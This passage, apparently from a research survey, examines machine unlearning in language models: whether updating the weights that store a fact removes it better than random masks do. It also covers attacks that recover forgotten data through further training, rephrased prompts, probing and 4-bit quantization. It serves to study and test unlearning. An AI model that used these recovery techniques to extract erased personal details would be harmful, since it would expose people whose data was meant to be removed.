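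MemFlex's results on the larger model also show that a method can make a model forget without accurately selecting the weights that store the knowledge. For email addresses, its selection was no better than chance (an AUC of 0.500), yet it matched the oracle on the forget set (1.6%), the retain set (100%) and MMLU (a loss of 1.5 points). The correct tokens in the retained answers were still the model's top predictions, but the probability of those answers was close to zero, compared with 99.9% for the oracle.

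### Leakage after further training

Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the forgotten details could return. They repeated the training that had taught the models to answer questions, using memorized details of other people. Like the original procedure, this training changed only the last two layers. Afterward, the researchers counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had a detail leaked at least once in 200 prompting attempts. The repeated training used no details of the forgotten people, so any that leaked must have survived unlearning, apart from lucky guesses.

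MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many of the forgotten email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise unlearning erases knowledge, while imprecise unlearning hides it.

On the smaller model, leakage could also depend on how much each method had made the model forget beforehand. The model still predicted 63% of the forget tokens after AlphaEdit and 37% after MemFlex, so many of the leaked details may never have been suppressed. The larger model is a better test because MemFlex and the oracle had made it forget equally. Boglioni and colleagues describe MemFlex as highly susceptible on email addresses without making an exception for the larger model. This supports their explanation, although MemFlex and the oracle also used different training settings.

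Low localization precision did not leave every type of detail easy to recover. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle on phone numbers and driver's license numbers, even though its localization precision was no better there. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model.

Guessing may explain part of the difference between types of detail. Boglioni and colleagues describe email addresses as more predictable than license numbers, so a model that has forgotten an address might still guess it from the person's name. SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak details of the same people. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some details are harder to unlearn, but those details could also be easier to guess. Running the same attack on a model that had never seen these people would separate the two explanations.

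LACUNA also artificially confines a person's details to a random 5% of the model's weights, whereas a model trained normally can use any of its weights to learn them. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localized. Even in LACUNA, the model needs more than the masked weights to recall a detail. The weights outside the mask help process the question, and the last two layers help turn the result into an answer. An imprecise update can therefore suppress the answer, but this doesn't show whether updating the storing weights works better.

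### Where WAGLE's weights fall

No one has tested WAGLE's masks on planted knowledge. Jia and colleagues did examine where an 80% mask fell on TOFU. It favoured the MLP, value and output matrices over the query and key matrices, and early and middle layers over late ones. A mask of the same size based on weight magnitude was distributed markedly differently. They connect the result with earlier work that found factual knowledge in MLP neurons, and add that important weights also lie outside those neurons.

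This distribution is consistent with storage in the MLP layers, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is stored there. WAGLE's score estimates how sensitive the forget loss is to each weight, and a loss can be sensitive to weights that merely carry information from one part of the model to another. The value and output matrices determine what information attention passes on, so changing them affects the answer directly. The query and key matrices only determine which words that information comes from. When attention is already heavily concentrated on certain words, small changes to the query and key matrices have little effect, and their gradients are small. This could produce the same distribution for any text, whatever the model had stored about it.

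The choice of loss is also a problem. Jia and colleagues examined a mask for refusal-based unlearning. This mask favours weights that can make the model refuse, and those weights may have little to do with the facts about the fictitious authors.

A useful control would be to recompute the mask using a forget set of text the model has never learned. If the value, output and MLP matrices still dominated the mask, the pattern would reflect the transformer's structure or the loss, and would be little evidence of where the model stores the authors' details.

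## Checking whether updating the storing weights unlearns better

The weights that store a fact may not be the best ones to change to remove it, because one layer can override what another contributes, and the weights that hold an unwanted fact may also hold facts worth keeping. Researchers find out which weights are best to change by updating different sets and comparing the resulting models.

### Editing a fact in different layers

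Model editing, which replaces one fact in a model with another, provided an early test. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, edited it at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn, and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found the fact.

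Causal tracing compares two runs of the model. In the first, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, random noise added to the subject's tokens cuts that probability to 0.001. The researchers then copy the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one and see how much of the answer returns:

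$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the copied outputs raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. The edits used ROME, which inserts a new fact by changing one MLP output matrix. An edit's score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

At layer 6, where ROME is normally used to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in edit success, and the choice of layer alone explained 94.7%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised that only to 94.8%.

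Those percentages make the result look slightly stronger than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. So most of the variation explained by layer probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, leaving little variation to predict from tracing.

Four other editing tasks give a better test, because success varied more within each layer. One of them, fact erasure, resembles unlearning because it lowers the probability of the true answer. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the researchers trained the edit on the same kind of noisy prompt that tracing uses.

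Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They still think tracing shows where the model's activations carry a fact, but that this is a separate question from where to intervene.

Activations can carry a fact through a layer whose weights don't store it, so these experiments don't show whether knowing where the fact is actually stored would help. They also tested edits to one fact at a time, whereas unlearning usually has to remove hundreds of facts without harming thousands of others.

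### Scored neurons against random ones

Lee and colleagues studied this question in unlearning. They first tested existing scores on TOFU, using NPO to unlearn 10% of the authors from LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They used each score to choose 10% of the model's value vectors, with a random mask of the same size as the control.

To get a whole trade-off curve from one run, they trained until the model had forgotten almost everything, then blended its weights with the original ones:

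$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad \alpha = 0,\ 0.05,\ \dots,\ 1$$

Each blend gives a forgetting score and a retention score, both based on extraction strength. The main measure is the area under the curve formed by these pairs of scores. The second is the logarithm of TOFU's forget quality at the blend where model utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Higher is better for both measures.

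| Value vectors trained | LLaMA: area | LLaMA: forget quality | OLMo: area | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 ± 0.005 | −14.87 ± 0.33 | 0.582 ± 0.001 | −14.13 ± 0.22 |
| Most active | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random mask had the best result in every column. Its lead over WAGLE on LLaMA's area was smaller than the standard deviation between random masks, but the gaps in the other three columns were clearer. The original models had forget quality values of −20.37 and −21.10.

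The learning rates may help explain why the scores did badly. Lee and colleagues set them so that each run forgot nearly everything, and the most active vectors and those selected by WAGLE needed only a sixth of the rate that random vectors did. The scores had apparently found vectors that strongly influenced the forget answers. But neurons that are very active on questions about one fictitious author are probably active on questions about the others too. NPO as used here had no retain loss, so nothing in training discouraged damage to the answers about other authors.

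WAGLE and MemFlex were not designed for value vectors, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. They adapted WAGLE by averaging its score over the weights in each vector, and this changes what the score measures. For a single token, the gradient at value vector $v_i$ is the neuron's activation $a_i$ times the gradient $g$ at the layer's output. Adding up weight times gradient over the vector gives

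$$\sum_j v_{ij}\,(a_i g_j) = a_i\,(v_i\cdot g)$$

Apart from its sign, this is the estimated effect of switching off the neuron. The first part of the adapted score therefore favours neurons that would matter if switched off, even though the experiment trains them instead.

Three further tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B partly address this objection. One restores WAGLE's original design, which scores individual weights and lets 80% of them change. Another uses RMU, the unlearning method Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a fixed random direction.

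| Test | WAGLE: area | Random: area | WAGLE: forget quality | Random: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value vectors, NPO | 0.526 | 0.521 ± 0.004 | −16.82 | −14.34 ± 0.48 |
| 10% of value vectors, RMU | 0.498 | 0.493 ± 0.003 | −19.15 | −18.95 ± 0.28 |
| 80% of single weights, NPO | 0.532 | 0.536 ± 0.001 | −13.54 | −11.40 ± 0.02 |

WAGLE was slightly ahead on area in the first two tests and behind on everything else. The last row is the fairest test of WAGLE. It is also the least likely to show a large gap, because two independent 80% masks share about 80% of their weights. The random mask still had better forget quality by about 2.

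### Facts planted in known neurons

Bad scores could explain all of these results. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues planted facts in known value vectors, so they didn't need scores to locate them. They first fine-tuned every weight of the model on only the retained authors, which produced the reference model that unlearning should ideally recover. Next they picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set. Finally, they unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once updating only the vectors that stored it (the oracle mask) and once updating a random set of equal size that contained none of them.

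They repeated this with five sets of masks and four forget losses: NPO, RMU, weighted gradient ascent and direct preference optimization. Weighted gradient ascent puts more weight on tokens the model predicts confidently, and direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The table gives the area under the trade-off curve.

| Forget loss | LLaMA: oracle | LLaMA: random | p-value | OLMo: oracle | OLMo: random | p-value |
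|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.609 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.52 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.66 | 0.568 | 0.561 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.37 | 0.439 | 0.437 | 0.62 |

The oracle mask was ahead in four of the eight comparisons, and the average difference was less than 0.001. On forget quality it was ahead in five, and the average difference was again close to zero. No p-value on either measure was below 0.3. A smaller test on LUME's fake personal records, with NPO and three sets of masks, gave 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for random vectors (p = 0.44).

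Two features of the data are better evidence than high p-values that the two masks work equally well. The differences go in both directions, so there is no sign of a small advantage that more seeds would confirm. The area measure can also detect a poor choice of neurons, since MemFlex trailed random selection by 0.04 and 0.07 in the earlier test. High p-values alone would not establish equivalence, as Habbati and colleagues' use of an equivalence test illustrates.

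The forget quality comparison is weaker evidence. The best average in the planted experiment was −8.56, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.0002 even if the logarithm is natural. So when utility had fallen by 5%, the test could still easily distinguish these models from the reference model. The comparison therefore covers masks partway through forgetting and can't show which would complete it with less damage.

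The design also limits how much an oracle mask could help. The model learned the retained authors by updating all its weights, so the storing vectors already held knowledge of those authors before training on the forget set began. The listed settings for the planting stage include a retain weight of 2, which suggests that this stage trained the storing vectors further on the retained authors as well as on the forget set. If so, updating only these vectors during unlearning gave no special protection to knowledge of the retained authors. A model trained in the ordinary way probably mixes its knowledge in the same way, so the experiment is realistic in this respect.

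The setup is less realistic in other respects. Lee and colleagues point out that real models don't learn facts through a fixed tenth of their value vectors. They chose 10% partly because the model learned about as well that way as when every weight could change. They also assume that facts are stored mainly in MLP layers, and they leave out attention. The four losses, as their appendix defines them, use only forget data, whereas most practical methods add a retain loss.

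Both masks were also random samples from the whole model, so each had vectors in every layer. The experiment therefore tests whether the exact vectors matter, not whether some layers are better places to intervene than others.

### Cancelling a fact from somewhere else

The losses so far depend only on the model's answers or on its activations in one layer. To test whether this indirectness hides the benefit of knowing the right vectors, Lee and colleagues trained each layer's MLP output to match the reference model's by minimising the squared distance between them. This is impossible in practice, because the reference model is what unlearning is meant to replace. They compared one oracle mask with three random masks on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and training with the random masks reproduced the reference outputs about as well as training with the oracle mask.

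Simple algebra shows how this can happen, since an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors. Suppose planting changed the storing vectors $S$ by $\Delta v_i$. If earlier layers already match, so that the activations stay fixed, the random vectors $R$ can undo the effect on token $t$ by changing so that

$$\sum_{j\in R} a_j(t)\,\Delta v_j = -\sum_{i\in S} a_i(t)\,\Delta v_i$$

A 10% mask gives LLaMA-3.1-8B about 1,400 trainable vectors per layer. They can satisfy this equation exactly for up to about 1,400 tokens if the tokens activate the neurons differently enough. The 400 forget questions and answers contain many more tokens than that, so the match can only be approximate. But the tokens resemble one another, and an approximate match may be enough.

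Cancelling a fact can have side effects that removing it would not. As an example, we can compare one entry in a storing neuron's value vector with one in a random neuron's. Planting the fact raised the storing neuron's entry by 0.5.

| Prompt | Storing neuron's activation | Random neuron's activation | Planted effect | After lowering the random neuron's entry by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget question | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
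| Unrelated question | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Changing the random neuron fixes the forget question, as reversing the planted change would have, but unlike the reversal it also disturbs the unrelated question. With 1,400 vectors to adjust, training can spread the correction across them and keep such disturbances small. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the disturbances were no larger, on average, than the damage from updating the storing vectors.

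The other difference, which doesn't show in the model's answers, is that the storing neuron still has its extra 0.5 after cancellation, and any later change to the random neuron could bring the fact back. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention immediately after unlearning but did not train the unlearned models further, so their results don't show whether the fact is equally hard to recover.

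### When one route nearly always wins

Qian and colleagues planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either a LoRA adapter or the model's own weights. They tested whether a localization score could be used to identify which route had stored each fact, and whether unlearning through that route worked better. The score identified the route with an AUC of 0.981. They then used NPO to unlearn each of 36 facts through both routes, with about 6 million trainable parameters. The storing route worked better for only 17 facts, while LoRA worked better for 35.

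The figure of 17 follows almost entirely from LoRA's success, rather than from a failure of localization. The appendix doesn't give the number of facts stored through each route, but the other figures fit an even split. The paper mentions 18 pairs, and two groups of 18 allow 18 × 18 = 324 comparisons. The full AUC of 0.98148 equals 318/324, and a second, adjusted AUC of 0.92593 equals 300/324.

Suppose each route stored 18 of the 36 facts. If the one fact on which updating LoRA did worse was stored in LoRA, then the storing route was the better one to update for the other 17 LoRA facts and for none of the backbone facts, which gives exactly 17 of 36. If that fact was stored in the backbone, the storing route was the better one for 19. Even a localization score that always identified the storing route would have picked the better route for unlearning no more often than this.

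The experiment still provides evidence against always updating the storing weights, since on this reading LoRA beat the backbone on all 18 facts that the backbone had stored. But the two routes differ in more than location. A LoRA adapter with 6 million trainable numbers can change far more than 6 million entries of the matrices it modifies, and the same learning rate can affect the two routes very differently. LoRA may have been the stronger tool in these runs regardless of where the facts were stored, just as most layers were better than the last one for editing.

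LoRA's general advantage could hide a smaller benefit from unlearning a fact through the same route that stored it. If so, LoRA's lead would be larger on facts that LoRA had stored. Qian and colleagues report LoRA's average lead over all 36 facts (0.19) but don't split it by route. The closest figure they report is a correlation of −0.23 between the localization score and LoRA's lead. With 36 facts, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance nearly one time in five, and the paper doesn't state which route a high score indicates.

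One of the ten selection methods they compared chose value vectors by a storage score. On TOFU, this method did worse than random selection. It trailed the revised masks by 0.033 with NPO and 0.162 with SimNPO, whereas random selection trailed them by less than 0.01. On LACUNA, it did better than random selection, scoring 5.84 against 5.11 with NPO and 1.49 against 1.04 with SimNPO.

LACUNA scattered its planted details over individual weights, but these experiments selected whole value vectors. Outside the last two layers, about 15% of the 4,096 weights in any value vector belong to the forget mask, and chance variation moves that share by only about half a percentage point, so even a perfect score could hardly find vectors with more than 17%. The differences between methods must therefore come almost entirely from something other than how many storing weights each selection contained. Some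 neurons were better places to intervene, although nearly all of them stored the same share of the unwanted details. The LACUNA result therefore gives little support to the idea that finding the storing weights helps when they have a definite location.

### Where the choice of layer helps

A study of models that answer questions about images suggests the opposite. *Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove facts about particular people without a retain set. It distinguishes where the model uses a person's identity, where it stores that identity, and where a change would least harm its vision.

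For the first part, they used causal tracing on LLaVA-1.5-7B. When the model had to recognise a person from a photograph, the MLP outputs that mattered most were in layers 7 to 12.

To test storage, they took MLP weights from the model that had learned about the people and put them into the model as it was before, starting at the first layer and adding more layers each time. Transplanting all the MLP weights restored about 80% of the gain from transplanting both MLP and attention weights, compared with 58% for attention weights alone. The MLP transplant would have changed little if these layers only passed the information along. The gain per layer was largest in layers 8 to 15, which overlap with the layers found by tracing.

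The third test compared squared gradients for questions about a person's identity with those for questions about visible details, such as hair colour. The two overlapped less in the language model's MLP layers than in its attention layers or the parts that process images. Updating the MLP layers should therefore interfere less with vision.

Their method trains LoRA adapters only on the MLP layers with the strongest tracing effects. It combines NPO with a loss that preserves the model's own answers about visible details in the forget images. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it reduced correct answers about the people to forget from 84% to 36%, while plain NPO reduced them to 60%. Correct answers about retained people fell from 83% to about 75% with their method and about 74% with plain NPO. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the layer choice from that of the extra loss. A more direct comparison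 applied NPO to different groups of layers, and the layers with the strongest tracing effects gave better results than random, middle-ranked or bottom-ranked layers.

This result is compatible with the earlier ones. Ko and colleagues compared layers, whereas Lee and colleagues compared neurons spread over every layer. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, but that tracing individual facts doesn't help to choose it. Tracing averaged over many people could still identify layers where intervening works well for any fact. Researchers would have to plant facts in late layers and see whether the best place to unlearn them moves there too to find out whether storage is the reason.

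Chen and colleagues found in their own tests that localization did not greatly outperform random selection, and they attributed its better record in unlearning to the stability of MLP circuits. But when Lee and colleagues tested factual knowledge whose location in MLP value vectors was known from the start, updating random vectors worked as well as updating the ones that stored it. Finding a stable location helps little if updating many other locations works equally well.

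### Why LACUNA's oracle did well

The results of LACUNA and the planted TOFU experiment seem opposite, but they may not conflict because the two studies made different comparisons. In the TOFU experiment, Lee and colleagues compared an oracle mask with a random one under the same loss. In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues compared an oracle mask with other methods, each with its own loss. The model unlearned with the oracle mask forgot well, kept the retained answers and leaked little after further training, but they did not test a random mask with the oracle's loss. The two results would conflict only if a random mask did badly in that test.

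It might do badly because LACUNA stores the details to retain and the details to forget in different weights, which should make it easier to forget one set without harming the other. LACUNA's oracle cannot change any weight in the retained people's masks, whereas Lee and colleagues' oracle vectors also held retained knowledge.

However, results from the larger LACUNA model suggest that separate storage wasn't essential. SimNPO, which could change every weight, also kept all the retained answers when the questions had their original wording. The oracle did better on reworded retain questions when the forget set was birth cities or driver's license numbers, with extraction strengths of 97% and 99%, compared with 81% and 82% for SimNPO. But MemFlex scored 97% on both, even though its localization precision was at chance. Separate storage also can't explain the oracle's good general ability,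 because all the weights, including those in the forget mask, had been trained on ordinary text.

Another difference is that LACUNA's oracle trains on the retain set, through its gradient difference loss, and the planted TOFU experiment doesn't. While tuning the oracle, Boglioni and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on the forget set alone, but chose gradient difference because it kept the retained answers stable. Restricting updates to the true mask apparently didn't protect the retained details well enough by itself, even though those details were stored in other weights.

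This helps explain why the oracle did well, but not why it would beat a random mask. A retain loss would also help a random mask, perhaps more than it helps the oracle. In the two-neuron example, it would penalise the change of −3 on the unrelated question and push training towards a correction with fewer side effects.

That leaves recovery after further training, which only LACUNA measured. An update with a random mask might only cancel a fact, so the model could give the same answers as with the oracle mask but leak more after further training. Both studies would then be right. The existing leakage results only partly support this explanation, because SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did on phone and license numbers.

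### An experiment that would decide

Boglioni and colleagues released LACUNA's models and masks, so running the missing control would not require planting new details. The control would run gradient difference with three masks, each covering 15% of the eligible weights: the oracle mask, the retain mask, which covers the weights that hold the retained details, and a random sample of the 70% of eligible weights that hold no planted details. The three masks should cover the same share of each matrix, and each should have its own tuned learning rate. They should be compared at the same level of forgetting.

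| Possible reason for the oracle's success | Oracle compared with random mask | Retain mask compared with random mask |
|---|---|---|
| It changes the storing weights | Oracle does less damage or leaks less later | No clear prediction |
| It avoids the retained details' weights | No difference | Retain mask loses more retained details |
| It has a retain loss or makes a small update | No difference | No difference |

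Repeating the runs without the retain loss would show how much that loss contributes. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a tie on forgetting and retention is more likely than a difference, at least before further training. Leakage is harder to predict and matters more, because comparing it would show whether updating the storing weights removes something that cancellation leaves behind.

LACUNA's released models can't show what happens when retained and unwanted facts share weights. Researchers could test this within a single model in the TOFU setup by planting some of the retained authors in the same value vectors as the forget set and others in a separate 10%, then unlearning through the oracle mask. If separate storage protects retained knowledge, the model should remember the separately stored authors better than those that share vectors with the forget set.

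## Testing masked unlearning against relearning, quantization and probing

A model can stop giving an answer while the fact stays in its weights. Unlearning may have taught it to refuse, blocked the answer for one phrasing of the question, or offset the stored fact with a change elsewhere in the weights. Ordinary question-answer tests can't distinguish these outcomes from erasure. Researchers therefore retrain or quantize the unlearned model, or probe its internal state, to check whether the fact is still there.

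| Test | What researchers do | What recovery suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning attack | Train the unlearned model further | Some knowledge survived, unless the training taught it again |
| Alternative prompts | Rephrase the question or offer a choice of answers | Unlearning blocked one format |
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to read the fact from internal activations | The model still represents the fact, even if it no longer uses it |
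| Quantization | Round the weights to fewer bits | The update was too small or fragile to survive rounding |

The interpretation of a relearning attack depends on its training data. If the attack trains on the forgotten facts, even a model that never knew them could learn them, so a reference model retrained without those facts should go through the same attack. Training on some forgotten facts and testing others avoids this problem if the facts are independent. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and most of the unlearned models regained the target knowledge even after benign retraining.

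### Why a mask could help or hurt

There are reasons to expect masks to make unlearning easier to reverse, and reasons to expect the opposite. Freezing most weights leaves more of the original model intact, including any frozen weights that hold the fact, so a little further training might restore it. But if the same total change falls on fewer weights, each one moves further, and the change may be harder to reverse or round away. An update of total length $L$ spread evenly over $n$ weights moves each of them by

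$$|\delta| = \frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so with a 1% mask each selected weight moves ten times as far.

Suppose a full update moves every weight by 0.001 and a masked update of equal length moves 1% of them by 0.01. An attacker whose optimizer moves each weight by 0.0001 per step needs 10 steps to reverse the full update and 100 to reverse the masked one. But the attacker might restore the answer just as well by changing the weights that the mask froze, and 10 steps on all the weights cover the same total distance as either update.

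At a given learning rate, the first steps move each selected weight about as far with a mask as without one, so a mask doesn't by itself make the changes to individual weights larger. Larger changes require a higher learning rate or longer training, and an experiment that changes these along with the mask can't isolate the mask's effect.

### Finding the layers that look up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on a theory of how transformers recall facts. In this theory, early MLP layers look up information about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, and add it to the model's internal representation of the name. Later layers extract that information and turn it into an answer. If unlearning changes only the extraction, another prompt or further training might still recover the sport, so the method updates only the MLPs that look it up.

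They used 1,567 athletes from three sports and three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the activations after each layer to predict an athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they selected the MLPs in those layers. They left out the attention heads that also affected this information because earlier studies had found that MLPs do most of the lookup.

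Probes of this kind need a small set of possible answers, so for CounterFact, whose facts are more varied, they used path patching, which alters what one component sends to another and measures the effect on the answer. They first identified the components that directly influenced the answer, then the MLPs that influenced it most through those components. The localization is therefore partly manual, and it selects whole modules rather than individual weights with high saliency scores.

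They compared the fact-lookup MLPs with components chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation. Both methods rank components by their effect on the final answer. They also tested random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and a full update. The masks based on fact lookup, causal tracing, attribution patching and random choice contained the same number of parameters.

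### Asking in a different format

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues made a model unlearn the sport of every basketball player in the dataset while training it on the other athletes and on ordinary text. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport for the basketball players.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
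| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Updating the weights chosen by attribution patching made the model forget only in the original format. Updating the fact-lookup MLPs worked much better, but so did updating all the weights. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The fact-lookup update scored 11.0% and the full update 19.6%. A model that chooses basketball less often than chance has learned to avoid it, so the gap between these scores doesn't show that the fact-lookup update erased more. The random mask is a poor control because it barely made the model forget. It used training settings tuned for causal tracing, and different settings might have worked better.

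Other experiments replaced facts with false ones, for example by changing the sports of 16 or 64 athletes. In every task, the new answers carried over best to multiple-choice questions when the fact-lookup MLPs were updated. For the edited athletes, this approach beat the other localization methods by more than 40%. It also beat updating an equal number of random MLPs with the same training settings. This is good evidence that the choice of layers matters, as Ko and colleagues found for facts about people in photographs.

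The lead over a full update is harder to attribute to the mask, because the two methods also used different settings. In the experiment with 64 athletes on Gemma-7B, the learning rate was five times as high for the fact-lookup MLPs as for the full update, and the loss that taught the false sports had 25 times the weight. Guo and colleagues tuned these settings separately for each method, so the experiment compares the complete methods fairly but doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

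### Relearning and reading the activations

For the relearning attack, Guo and colleagues trained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The attack recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when they had used causal tracing to choose which weights to update, but only about 20% when they had updated the fact-lookup MLPs. However, in their appendix they describe updating the full model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs as "competitive" with updating the fact-lookup MLPs. The results therefore show that causal tracing was a poor way to choose weights, but give much weaker evidence that identifying the lookup layers helped.

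If these figures are accuracies, 20% is below the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among three sports. The model had learned false answers, which may have persisted through the attack. A model can therefore resist relearning because it has firmly learned a false answer, even if traces of the original fact remain.

The attack was uninformative on the other tasks. When the researchers had edited the model to give a different sport for every player in one sport, training on half the players taught it the answer for the rest, so all methods regained 100% accuracy. On CounterFact, no method regained more than 7%.

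They also trained probes on the retained athletes and applied them to the edited ones. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, the probes still recovered the original sport in the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the fact-lookup MLPs, the probes detected the original sport least often and the false one earliest.

This result is partly due to the transformer architecture, because changing a later layer cannot alter the activations of an earlier one. In Gemma-7B, causal tracing and attribution patching both tended to select later MLPs. The researchers had also used probes to choose the fact-lookup layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the full update and updates to all MLPs or random MLPs did about as well. Habbati and colleagues found a similar result in image classifiers, where the forgotten class was about equally recoverable after updates with SalUn's mask,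 a random mask or no mask.

The evidence is mixed on whether causal tracing fails because it targets extraction. In one CounterFact experiment, the causal tracing mask contained 36% of the fact-lookup parameters and 30% of the parameters in extraction MLPs, so it didn't favour extraction.

### How rounding brings text back

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Many people use it to run models on cheaper hardware, so it can undo unlearning without anyone intending an attack. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles or the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with methods that included a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

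These percentages appear to compare each unlearned model with the original model at the same precision. In the Harry Potter test, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set lowered the verbatim memorization score from 99.8 to 13.0. Rounding raised it to 75.6, or 89% of the rounded original model's 85.3. A model retrained without the books scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after, so rounding doesn't reveal text that a model never learned. Rounding to 8 bits changed the unlearned models much less.

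In the simplest form of quantization, each weight moves to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. With $N$ bits, the spacing is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum covers a group of weights. If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, the grid points are 0.1 apart at 4 bits and 0.00625 apart at 8 bits. Here is what happens to one weight:

| | Exact value | 4 bits | 8 bits |
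|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.23125 |
| After an update of 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.2375 |
| After an update of 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.33125 |

Quantizing to 4 bits removes the small update but quantizing to 8 bits does not, and neither removes the larger one. Unlearning usually relies on low learning rates to protect utility. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that, as a result, most weights round to the same values before and after unlearning.

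This explanation is incomplete, because a small change can still cross a rounding boundary. Moving a weight from 0.249 to 0.251 changes its 4-bit value from 0.2 to 0.3. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change $\delta$ smaller than the rounding step $\Delta$ crosses one with probability $|\delta|/\Delta$, and the rounded weight then changes by $\Delta$. With a step of 0.1, an update of 0.01 would leave 90% of the weights unchanged at 4 bits and move the other 10% by 0.1, so the average change would still be 0.01. Rounding therefore makes the update sparse and noisy but does not remove it on average.

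Quantization noise may be enough to bring the forgotten text back if forgetting holds only within a narrow range of weight values. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adds a regularization term that makes forgetting less sensitive to small weight changes. Its models behaved much the same at 4 bits as at full precision.

### A module mask with a larger learning rate

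Zhang, Wang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger changes to fewer modules. It scores each module by the size of its forget gradient, $s_i = \|\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_f\|$, and trains only the highest-scoring ones. In the Harry Potter tests, these were the top 1% or 10%, depending on the retain loss. The learning rate was 0.0001, ten times that of the original methods. The score adds up gradients across a module without adjusting for the module's size, so it can favour large modules.

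The table shows the Harry Potter results at 4 bits. Each pair gives the score without SURE, then with it.

| Method | Verbatim text (lower is better) | Answers about the books (lower is better) | Retained knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 17.9 / 0.0 | 33.7 / 4.8 | 51.9 / 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 75.6 / 16.4 | 34.6 / 28.4 | 51.3 / 35.5 |
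| NPO, retain training | 66.0 / 0.0 | 31.9 / 24.4 | 53.2 / 43.2 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 70.9 / 16.1 | 34.2 / 36.9 | 50.4 / 34.9 |

SURE greatly reduced verbatim recall but had less effect on the model's ability to answer questions about the books, except when used with gradient difference. It also lowered retained knowledge by 6 to 16 points. With gradient difference, the model's scores on tests of truthfulness and trivia fell to almost zero.

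The mask usually makes the higher learning rate usable. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the mask but kept that learning rate, retained knowledge at full precision fell to 1.6 or less with three of the methods, compared with 46.5 to 49.4 with the mask. With NPO and retain training, retained knowledge was higher without the mask (54.2 compared with 46.1), but scores for truthfulness and trivia were lower.

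They didn't quantize these unmasked models or test random modules, so the mask's own effect on recovery after quantization is unknown. In a separate test on news articles, they trained the top 50%, 10%, 5% or 1% of modules, and all these models resisted recovery at 4 bits. This suggests the learning rate matters more than the size of the mask.

### Later tests of rounding

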